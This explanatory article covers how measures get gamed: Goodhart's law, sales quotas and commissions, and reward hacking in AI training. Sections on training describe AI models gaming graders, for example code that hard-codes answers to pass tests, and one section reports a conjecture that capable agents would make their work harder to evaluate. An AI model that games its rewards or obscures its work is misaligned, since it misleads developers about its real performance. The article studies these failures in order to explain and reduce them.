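# How people and AI systems game the measures they are judged by

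## What does it mean to game a measure?

To game a measure is to raise a number used to judge performance without advancing the goal the number is meant to track. People do it wherever pay, promotion or funding depends on a figure. AI models do it too, because developers train them to raise a score.

A firm that wants more customers might pay its sales representatives a small sum for every call they log, because those who call more people tend to sell more. One representative notices that an unanswered call takes twenty seconds, while a conversation with a buyer takes twenty minutes. The representative therefore keeps a list of dead lines and closed offices and calls them every afternoon, logging each call accurately even though the firm gains nothing from them.

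The number of calls is a *measure*, a number used to judge performance. The firm's *true goal* is what it wants to bring about, in this case paying customers. Firms can seldom measure the true goal well, or soon enough to base pay on it, so they base pay on a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the goal. An *optimiser* is any person or process that searches for whatever scores highest, such as the representative or a training algorithm. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches. A representative whose income depends on the call count will search harder than one who only receives praise for it. *Gaming* is raising a measure by means that do not serve the true goal.

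### Where the idea comes from

The usual name for the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and one of his first tasks was to find out whether incomes and interest rates predict how much money people hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that his 1970 estimates showed a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used these estimates as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the estimates predicted, and the relationship broke down.

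Goodhart attributed a large part of the problem to the change of rules, while critics blamed lax policy. Banks now competed for deposits, and they bid deposit rates so high that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such loans increase the money total without funding any purchases. He also observed that such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, but that the worst breakdown almost always involved the money total the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

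Goodhart turned the observation into a joke at a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the bank traces the law to his paper on British monetary management. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he quotes it as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." and calls it "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

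The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view through his work on evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. The more governments use a social indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

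The second half of that sentence goes beyond Goodhart, who was concerned with a statistic that stopped working. Campbell also worried about damage to what the statistic was meant to measure. His example was police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some officers left complaints off the books until they had solved them, which distorted the figure. Some also undermined justice itself by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to a string of old break-ins. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source, believed that many of these confessions were false.

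Campbell, who admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, compared Chicago's elections with its census. The elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census and doubted the vote. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census figures for much until shortly before he wrote.

The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. She tightened a line that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier in a book on accountability. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes between students less and less as everyone comes to expect it.

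Strathern's wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it makes a stronger claim because it drops his "tend to". Goodhart's weaker claim fits the evidence better. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds and found that performance on the true objective rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of their experiments.

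A fourth version came from management research, also in 1975. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of the original essay, describes an American insurance company that gave outstanding staff a raise of 5 percent and nearly everyone else 4 percent. A worker with three absences or late arrivals within six months lost the whole raise. The company got attendance, though in Kerr's words it was "hoping for performance, while rewarding attendance".

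The same company judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain about being paid too little but rarely about being paid too much, and new clerks soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr thought such arrangements were common because managers like simple, countable standards and because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others.

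### Sales pay, customer success and training by reward

Most sales jobs combine a fixed *salary* with pay that depends on results, in the form of a *bonus* (a lump sum) or a *commission* (a percentage of what the representative sells). The firm sets a *quota*, the sales level that a representative must reach in a period, often a quarter, to earn a bonus or a higher commission. Under an *accelerating commission*, the percentage rises with the amount sold in the period. Suppose the quota is $250,000 a quarter, and the commission is 8 percent up to the quota and 12 percent beyond it. A $50,000 sale then earns the representative $6,000 in a quarter when they have already met the quota, but $4,000 in a quarter that ends below quota. Moving the sale from one quarter to the other to earn the higher commission is a *timing game*. Many firms also count activity, such as calls and meetings, because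 a large contract can take most of a year to close, while managers can count calls every week.

*Customer success* is the job of getting existing customers, mostly of subscription software, to keep using and renewing the product. The staff set up the software, train users, watch for inactive accounts and prepare renewals. The work matters because a customer who leaves after one year may have brought in less than it cost to win them. Firms judge it mainly by *gross revenue retention*, the share of last period's recurring revenue that the same customers still pay, and *net revenue retention*, which also counts their added purchases. If customers who paid $1 million last year now pay $900,000 for the same subscriptions and $150,000 for extras, gross retention is 90 percent and net retention is 105 percent.

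Part of an AI model's training also uses a score. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During this part of training, the model attempts a task, and a grader gives the attempt a score called a *reward*, which the training algorithm is designed to increase. The algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this process many times.

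For computer code, the grader can be a program that runs tests. Where quality is a matter of taste or judgement, developers collect ratings from people, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. A model can be trained on these rewards without having information about them or pursuing them as a goal.

The reward is nearly always a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the common ones: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Karwowski and colleagues also argue that developers should often treat a reward as a proxy for the objective, not as its definition.

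*Reward hacking* is gaming in which an AI model scores highly without doing the intended task. For example, if a grader checks a sorting program on three lists, code that recognises those lists and prints stored answers will pass every test without being able to sort. According to Rogero, early systems came upon high-scoring tricks "more or less by accident", and training strengthened the tricks because they scored well.

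### What separates gaming from failure and from fraud

The word "gaming" has no universally accepted definition, according to Hood and Piotrowska in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. They date its current use in economics and public administration to the early 2000s, and they expect people to disagree about whether a given case is a trick or a sensible workaround. Their clearest example is a cartoon from a Soviet magazine, in which a nail factory with a target set in tons meets it by making one gigantic nail. The factory really does produce the required weight and breaks no rule, but a single giant nail is obviously not what the planners wanted.

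An honest effort that fails can leave the same record as gaming. A sales representative who calls forty well-chosen prospects and sells nothing has the same call count and the same lack of orders as one who calls forty dead lines. The difference is that if the firm stopped paying per call, only the first would still have a reason to make those calls.

Some measures were poor from the start. If a firm's customers buy only through written tenders, the number of calls is a poor guide to sales, whether or not anyone's pay depends on it. Staff who turned up did what Kerr's attendance rule rewarded, but attendance had never been much of a guide to how well they worked. Goodhart's law, by contrast, describes a measure that was informative until someone put pressure on it. A firm can replace a poor measure with a better one, but the better one will come under the same pressure as soon as pay depends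 on it.

Fraud, unlike gaming, involves a false record. A representative who logs calls that never took place commits fraud, and an auditor with the phone company's records can prove it. The same records would match every line of the dead-line caller's log. Hood and Piotrowska compare gaming to tax avoidance, which exploits loopholes, rather than tax evasion, which involves lying about income. They also limit the term "gaming" to conduct that people do not clearly pursue for personal gain. That limit suits officials protecting a department's budget, but it cannot apply to sales, where the pay plan is meant to work through personal gain.

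Real cases are harder to classify. A representative might make all the day's calls between noon and one, when most prospects are at lunch and voicemail picks up. The calls and the prospects are real. If noon is the representative's only free hour, this is an honest effort with poor results. If the representative has free mornings, knows that people answer then, and still waits for noon because voicemail is quicker, that is gaming the measure. The call log looks the same in both cases, so a manager would have to know about the free mornings to tell them apart.

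Or suppose a customer who was ready to sign in April signs on 30 March in return for 10 percent off, and the sale carries the representative over the quota. The sale is genuine and the customer is pleased, but the firm has given up a tenth of the price to move the date. That is gaming if the date makes no difference to the firm. But the sales director, who also has a quarterly target, may have approved the discount. Goodhart noted in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may let manipulation pass. Kerr suspected that some organisations that complain about a behaviour are getting what they want. Whether the early sale is gaming therefore depends on whose goal counts as the true one. The representative and the director have gamed the measure together if the owners would rather have had the full price in April, but not if the owners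 badly needed the revenue in March.

The line between gaming and fraud can also depend on a definition. Suppose a representative ticks a box marked "conversation" in the log after leaving a voicemail. If the firm has never defined a conversation, this is close to what Hood and Piotrowska call creative categorisation, which means putting an item in the more favourable of two categories because ordinary language allows it. But if the staff handbook defines a conversation as two people speaking, the tick is a false record. A firm can therefore reduce the opportunities for gaming by writing tighter definitions, but only up to a point. Hood and Piotrowska found that new categories meant to limit gaming in British public spending also created new opportunities for it.

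## Why does pursuing a proxy make it fail?

A proxy can mislead a firm even when nobody is trying to game it. A firm that picks the highest scorers will tend to overrate them, and paying people for the score also changes what they do. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause such failures and often occur together.

### Four mechanisms

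In their basic set-up, a decision-maker accepts whatever scores above some threshold on the proxy.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the proxy. A firm that hires the trainees with the highest sales in a trial month gets people who sell well, but also people who had a lucky month. The higher the firm sets the sales cutoff, the more luck it should expect among those who meet it.

*Extremal* failure occurs when the highest scores arise under conditions unlike those in which a firm checked the proxy. Suppose a software company finds that customers who download more data are more likely to renew. The customer who downloads the most may be copying everything before moving to a competitor. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. The company may have fitted too simple a rule to its ordinary customers, or the rule may be correct for them but not for customers with extreme download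 volumes, where something different happens. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

*Causal* failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Customers who attend training sessions may renew more often only because committed customers do both. In that case, handing out gift cards to fill the sessions would raise attendance but not renewals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical AI example in which informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better.

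*Adversarial* failure involves a second party whose aims differ from the decision-maker's. Sometimes the decision-maker creates those aims by offering an incentive, as with the representative who calls dead lines because the firm pays per call. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In other cases the second party already had its own aims. For example, an agency that sells lists of prospects might learn which job titles score highly in a buyer's system and fill its lists with those titles.

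*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four types, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some merit. An adversary usually works through one of the other mechanisms, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. Ordinary noise makes a high score overstate the true value, but the score is still a useful indicator.

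### Noise, and why its shape matters

Suppose an applicant's score is their true value plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. The expected value of an applicant is then

score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise).

If the value and the noise have equal variance, an applicant's expected value is half their score. An applicant who scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck. If the noise has three times the variance of the value, that applicant's expected value is only 1.

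The firm should still prefer this applicant to one who scores 3, but it should not base its sales forecast on a value of 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to deal with, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure unavoidable. The two views are compatible because the correction removes the bias from the firm's forecast but does not reveal which high scorers were lucky.

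Normally distributed noise almost never produces huge errors, but sales figures often contain windfalls. Suppose that representatives' true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is exactly right for 99 in 100 of them. The hundredth, chosen at random, inherits a giant account that adds 20 points. Representatives who score between 2 and 10 have an average true value of about 2.4. Those who score above 10 have an average of zero, because almost anyone with the giant account would score that high, so a firm that promotes only its very top scorers gets average people.

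This is a simplified version of what *heavy-tailed* noise does. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

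Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this reasoning to a common safeguard in AI training. When developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Training then maximises

average reward − β × divergence,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, in full) compares how likely the new and old models are to produce each output. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of that ratio. Developers hope that a model close to the original will produce only the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

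Divergence is a weak constraint because it averages, over the new model's outputs, the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. If an output becomes a million times likelier, the logarithm is only about 14, and it counts only as often as the new model produces that output. Suppose the reward equals true value plus a heavy-tailed error, so that under the old model the chance of an error above some large number *t* is 1/*t*³. A new model might produce errors above 1,000 once in a hundred outputs, where the old one did so once in a billion. That adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. The new model can therefore earn the same extra reward with arbitrarily little divergence and no gain in true value. If the tail were exponential, with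 a chance of e^(−*t*), each of these changes would require a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that when error is heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting model, yet are no more useful than it. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence raises true value without limit. The proof for heavy tails shows that such useless models exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the reward would rule them out but can also do harm. A share-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to take account of very large gains and losses.

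They then tested two open reward models to see which case applied. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for short texts with extreme scores and found little. A model that used the best of them in one output in a hundred would have a divergence of about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

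*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality declined under heavy optimisation, even though light tails should have made these reward models safe to optimise. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and value are not independent. For example, a reward model might score good and bad answers exactly right but make large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but its highest scores would still go to mediocre answers.

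### How pay redirects effort

Noise explains why a firm promotes the wrong people, but not why a capable representative starts calling dead lines. Economists explain the representative's behavior with models in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the measure captures some tasks better than others. In *Incentives in Organizations*, Gibbons (1998) says that models of performance measurement sharpened Kerr's argument about rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

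*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure punctuality, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are split. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to spend all those hours on finishing on time and none on detail, which makes the job worthless to the homeowner. The best contract of the simple kind the paper considers therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the builder does not object to risky pay.

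The argument weakens when tasks support each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the firm should pay more for the measured task. For example, a sales representative who must learn a customer's business to make the sale can also give that customer better advice afterwards. Commission should do less harm in that job than in one where selling and advising compete for the same hours.

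Holmstrom and Milgrom also compare their theory with Anderson and Schmittlein's studies of electronics manufacturers. Manufacturers tended to employ their own sales staff where an individual's sales were hard to measure, and independent representatives elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that sales staff also build goodwill, which nobody can measure, so a firm with poor sales data does better with employees on low commission. But the pattern also fits a second explanation they offer, which is that an employer can stop its staff from selling competitors' products on the side.

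Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk. A small model makes the first of these exact. Let a representative put effort e₁ into real sales conversations and e₂ into dead-line calls. Let f₁ and f₂ be the value to the firm of one unit of each kind of effort, and g₁ and g₂ the amount that one unit adds to the measure. Then:

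- value = f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂
- measure = g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂
- cost of effort = ½(e₁² + e₂²)
- pay = salary + b × measure

The representative chooses the effort that maximises pay minus the cost of effort. Raising e₁ slightly increases pay at the rate bg₁ and cost at the rate e₁, so the representative raises it until e₁ = bg₁. Likewise, e₂ = bg₂. Effort therefore follows the measure, and the values f₁ and f₂ don't affect it.

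The firm has to compensate the representative for the effort, or the representative will leave. It therefore cares about the *surplus*, which is value minus the cost of effort, or b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g). The surplus is largest when b = (f·g) ÷ (g·g).

Now suppose a real conversation is worth 1 and a dead-line call is worth nothing, so f = (1, 0), but a dead-line call adds twice as much to the measure as a real conversation does, so g = (1, 2). Then f·g = 1 and g·g = 5, so the best rate is 1/5 = 0.2.

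| Pay rate b | Real effort | Dead-line effort | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (best) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Undistorted effort | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a pay rate of 1, the measure is very high but the arrangement loses 1.5. If the rate is above 0.4, the firm would do better to pay no commission. The measure is 1 both at the best rate and under undistorted effort, although the value is five times as high under undistorted effort. No pay rate can reach the undistorted surplus of 0.5, because b changes how hard the representative works but not what they work on. The best rate achieves one fifth of that surplus here. In general, the fraction is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

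Random error in the measure is a separate problem from distortion. If the error has variance σ² and the representative's aversion to risk is r, the best rate falls to f·g ÷ (g·g + rσ²), because the firm must compensate the representative for uncertain pay. Averaging over more months reduces random error but not distortion, since dead-line calls count double every month.

### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

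In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a strict standard for rewards in AI training. They call a proxy *unhackable* if a change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. According to a summary by Karwowski and colleagues, Skalse's group showed that no non-trivial proxy can guarantee this, whatever the environment and the true reward. A trivial proxy would give everything the same score.

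The sales model shows why the standard is so hard to meet. If the representative gives up one unit of real effort and adds one unit of dead-line effort, the measure rises by 1 and the value falls by 1. A swap that raises the measure and lowers the value exists whenever f and g point in different directions, however small the angle between them. A firm can prevent such swaps only by limiting the representative's choices, for instance with a dialling system that blocks dead numbers.

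A hackable proxy may still do no harm, because the standard concerns what is possible, not where training leads. Karwowski and colleagues saw true reward fall in only about a fifth of their experiments, and they explain geometrically when it falls. They describe a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the solid, this also raises true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower true reward.

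The same geometry applies to a working day. Suppose a representative has time for 30 conversations, 60 dead-line calls, or a mixture, and the firm counts every call equally. Starting from an empty day, the steepest way to raise the count is to add both kinds of call in equal numbers until the day is full, at 20 of each. After that, the representative can raise the count only by replacing each conversation with two dead-line calls. The count rises from 40 to 60 as conversations fall from 20 to zero.

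Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. The developer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step of training, the developer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved, and stops once the result drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the arrow for the call count has length √2, so the threshold is 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 while the day has room and 0.45 once it is full. The representative therefore stops at 20 conversations and 20 dead-line calls, before dead-line calls start to replace conversations, though the day could have held 30 conversations.

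In the experiments, the rule had the same drawback on a larger scale. It prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any of the possible true rewards within the angle θ might fall, even if most would still be rising. Its guarantee also no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the developer's estimate of θ.

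The simulated worlds were small: grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. The team made its proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. True reward fell less often when the angle was small, so the one-in-five figure depends on the mix and cannot be used as an estimate for language models.

### Is distortion inevitable for AI agents?

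Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' multitask model to AI agents. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of optimisation, not a bug that developers can correct. Their main proof assumes that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work has qualities, that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the agent has limited effort to divide.

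The proof also requires a formula for each quality's effective weight, which is the weight the agent acts as if it were giving that quality. If the evaluation covers a quality with true weight w and reward weight r, its effective weight is λr + (1 − λ)w. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. If the evaluation leaves a quality out, its effective weight is only (1 − λ)w. Qualities outside the evaluation therefore have the lowest effective weight relative to their true weight and receive too little effort.

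Suppose two qualities are equally important (w = 1), but the evaluation covers only one of them. With r = 1 and λ = ½, the effective weights are 1 for the covered quality and ½ for the other. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent devotes 80 percent of its effort to the covered quality, where 50 percent would be best. The total value is about 5 percent below the maximum.

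This result depends more on the formula than on the assumption about dimensions. Distortion arises when the reward gives some valued quality no weight, or gives the qualities the wrong relative weights. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score loses the most information because it compresses every quality into one number, but a single score that added up all the qualities at their true weights would distort nothing. In the sales model, f and g would then point in the same direction.

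That condition holds for most open-ended work. For example, a program's tests rarely cover how easily another programmer could maintain the program. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, might cover everything in some cases.

Wang and Huang's assumption that each quality depends only on its own share of effort is more doubtful. Careful reasoning can improve both accuracy, which a grader checks, and coherence, which it may not check, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's complementary tasks. Wang and Huang reply that this reduces the neglect of unchecked qualities without removing it. That is plausible, but it means that only the existence of some distortion is "inevitable", not its size. The proof also treats the evaluation as fixed, but they conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would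 put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

Wang and Huang also propose an index that developers could compute before releasing a model, which divides a quality's effective weight by its true weight. They claim that when all qualities respond to effort in the same way, a covered quality with an index below 1 receives too little effort. The two-quality example contradicts this. If r falls from 1 to 0.9, the covered quality's index is 0.95, yet it still receives 78 percent of the effort instead of the ideal 50 percent. When total effort is fixed, whether a quality receives too little depends on how its index compares with the others, not on whether it is below 1.

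Their other main claim is about agents that use software tools. Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds a quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of them in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but their proof does not establish this. In a version of the earlier example with many equally important qualities, the loss of value is about 5 percent if the evaluation covers half of them but only 0.5 percent if it covers one in a hundred, because so few covered qualities draw little effort away from the rest. If the reward instead keeps the same total weight as the true goal and puts it all on the covered qualities, the same drop in coverage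 raises the loss from about 11 percent to about 80 percent.

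## How do salespeople game quotas and commissions?

In the dead-line example, every unit of the measure earned the same pay. Most sales plans instead have a threshold, usually a quota. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) cites a survey in which only about 24 percent of firms paid straight commission, while the rest used some form of quota. If a quota period ends on 31 March, an order can be worth far more or far less to the salesperson that day than on 1 April, even if the date makes no difference to the firm.

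### Why thresholds move orders

Suppose a firm's only incentive for its sales representatives is a $1,500 bonus for each one who sells $300,000 in a quarter. In the last week of March, a customer is about to place a $40,000 order and would sign just before or just after the quarter ends, whichever the representative asked for.

A representative who has sold $270,000 so far will ask for a signature in March, because the order secures the bonus. One who has sold $310,000 already has the bonus. A March signature adds nothing to this quarter's pay, while an April signature counts toward the next quota, so it makes sense to let the customer wait. A representative who has sold $150,000 will also wait, because the quota is out of reach even with the order. Salespeople call such delays "sandbagging".

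None of this increases total sales over the two quarters. The firm may pay bonuses it would not otherwise have owed, and its quarterly figures reflect demand less accurately.

The commission plan affects which salespeople move orders and whether they move them earlier or later. Under an accelerating commission, the representative with $310,000 in sales would rather pull April's orders into March to earn the higher rate on them. If the firm caps commission, anyone who has reached the cap has a reason to delay further orders until the next period.

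Discounts make these games expensive. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (Froeb, 2013) describes a typical software plan that pays a salesperson 5 percent for selling $500,000 in a quarter and 8 percent for selling $1 million, rising to 25 percent at $8 million. If the rate reached applies to all of the quarter's sales, the dollar that brings the total to $1 million raises the commission from $50,000 to $80,000.

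Suppose a salesperson has two customers, each ready to sign a $600,000 contract, one in March and the other in April. A 30 percent discount would persuade the April customer to sign in March.

| | Sales | Rate | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deal in each quarter | $600,000 + $600,000 | 5% | $60,000 |
| Both in March, one at 30% off | $1,020,000 | 8% | $81,600 |

The salesperson gains $21,600. The firm gives up $180,000 in revenue and also pays the extra commission. The salesperson could offer a discount of up to one third before the total fell below $1 million.

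Much of the damage comes from applying the higher rate to all of the quarter's sales. If the firm paid 8 percent only on sales above $1 million and 5 percent on the rest, the same discount would cut the salesperson's commission from $60,000 to $51,600. The salesperson would then gain only from a discount of less than 12.5 percent.

### Evidence that orders move

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, found that American manufacturers' sales between 1985 and 1992 were higher at the end of a firm's own financial year, and lower at the start, than in the middle, even after accounting for ordinary seasonal patterns. Oyer could separate the two effects because manufacturers in the same industry end their financial years in different months. A December peak alone is weak evidence that salespeople are responding to their pay, because many customers buy more in December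 however a firm pays its sales force.

Annual quotas would produce that pattern, but Oyer worked from company accounts. Benson (2013) points out in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* that Oyer could not see pay plans or individual salespeople. Salespeople who simply worked harder towards the end of the year would also have produced a peak, as would executives chasing their own bonuses.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied individual deals at a leading vendor of enterprise software, large systems that companies can take years to choose and buy. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered close to 8,000 deals closed by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average value of about $350,000 and an average discount of more than 30 percent. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by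 closing it one quarter earlier or later, and estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close it in the quarter that earned them more.

Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more. Larkin estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. At about 1,100 deals of average value a year, that is roughly $23 million to $31 million annually. Froeb reports that the loss was about equal to the vendor's total commissions, and that 75 percent of sales closed on the last day of the quarter.

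One reader of Kwak's post, who claimed 25 years in the industry, objected that salespeople rarely have the authority to give discounts of 30 percent. The reader said that executives chasing quarterly numbers push for the discounts, and that customers have learned to wait for them. This probably explains some of the rush at the end of the quarter. It explains Larkin's main result less well, because general pressure to close deals would not make discounts follow each salesperson's own commission. But if managers had to approve the discounts, they took part in the gaming too.

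Larkin measured a cost of the plan but did not measure its overall effect. Kwak notes that the prospect of very high commission rates might make people work hard enough to cover the loss.

*Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes a contact lens manufacturer that paid each salesperson a salary plus a commission on quarterly sales above a quota and below a ceiling. A salesperson who had reached the ceiling, or who had no hope of making the quota, earned nothing by selling more before the quarter ended. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used the firm's records to estimate how burdensome each salesperson found extra effort, then simulated what each would sell under other plans. The firm introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Rigoglioso (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that revenue rose by 9 percent, or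 about $1 million a month.

This compares one firm before and after a change, though a rise during a recession is hard to attribute to the economy. It is less clear how much of the rise came from ending timing games. Chung and colleagues blame the old plan's poor results on its ceiling and on the firm's policy of raising quotas for people who had sold well. Both give salespeople a reason to work less, even if nobody changes the timing of an order. The 9 percent rise is therefore evidence of how much a badly designed plan can cost, but it can't be used to estimate how many orders salespeople were shifting.

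### Evidence that salespeople work harder

A representative who is $30,000 short of a quota can change the timing of an order, but can also visit more customers. Chung and colleagues use a small example to show why a firm might want a threshold. In it, *e* units of effort produce *e* units of sales and cost the salesperson *e*². With a commission of 10 per unit, the salesperson does best by selling 5 units, which leaves 25 after the cost of effort. If the firm adds a bonus of 30 for selling 10 units, the salesperson does better by selling 10, which leaves 30. The firm then pays 130. To get 10 units from commission alone, it would have to pay 20 per unit, or 200 in total.

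The saving assumes that the firm cannot cut the salary. Under the higher commission, the salesperson keeps 100 after the cost of effort. If the firm could cut the salary by 70, it would pay the same 130 for the same 10 units, with no threshold to game. The argument for bonuses is therefore strongest where firms cannot make such a cut.

Salespeople's effort also depends on how far they are from their quota. When Chung and colleagues make effort twice as burdensome, a salesperson who starts from zero gives up on the bonus and sells 2.5 units, while those who already have 5 or 7 units sell enough to reach the quota of 10.

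Salespeople can raise sales before a deadline by working harder or by pulling orders forward from later periods, but only pulling orders forward leaves a gap afterwards. Thomas Steenburgh used this difference in a 2008 study of the monthly sales of 2,570 salespeople at a large office equipment maker from 1999 to 2001. To account for customers' buying habits, he used the sales of independent resellers, whose pay gave them no reason to concentrate sales at the end of a quarter.

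Sales rose before the deadlines, but Steenburgh found no statistically significant fall afterwards. He estimated that about a tenth of the year-end rise came from orders pulled forward from January, though the data are consistent with anything from none to about a fifth.

Steenburgh also showed how the kind of data Oyer used can mislead. When he analysed average sales for each sales force and looked only at the turn of the year, he found a small December rise and a larger January fall, as if salespeople had just moved orders from January to December. But the quarterly bonuses had also raised sales in March, June and September, which inflated his estimate of sales in an ordinary month. Once he allowed for those peaks, the January fall was only 41 percent of the December rise. It shrank further when he analysed individual salespeople's sales.

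Chung and colleagues studied 348 salespeople, apparently at the same firm and in the same years, so the two papers should count as one case. The firm paid an average salary of $3,585 a month, a 1.5 percent commission, and bonuses of $1,500 for meeting each of three quarterly quotas and $4,000 for meeting the annual quota. It paid an extra 3 percent commission, with no cap, on sales beyond the annual quota. It also avoided raising a salesperson's quota because that person had sold well.

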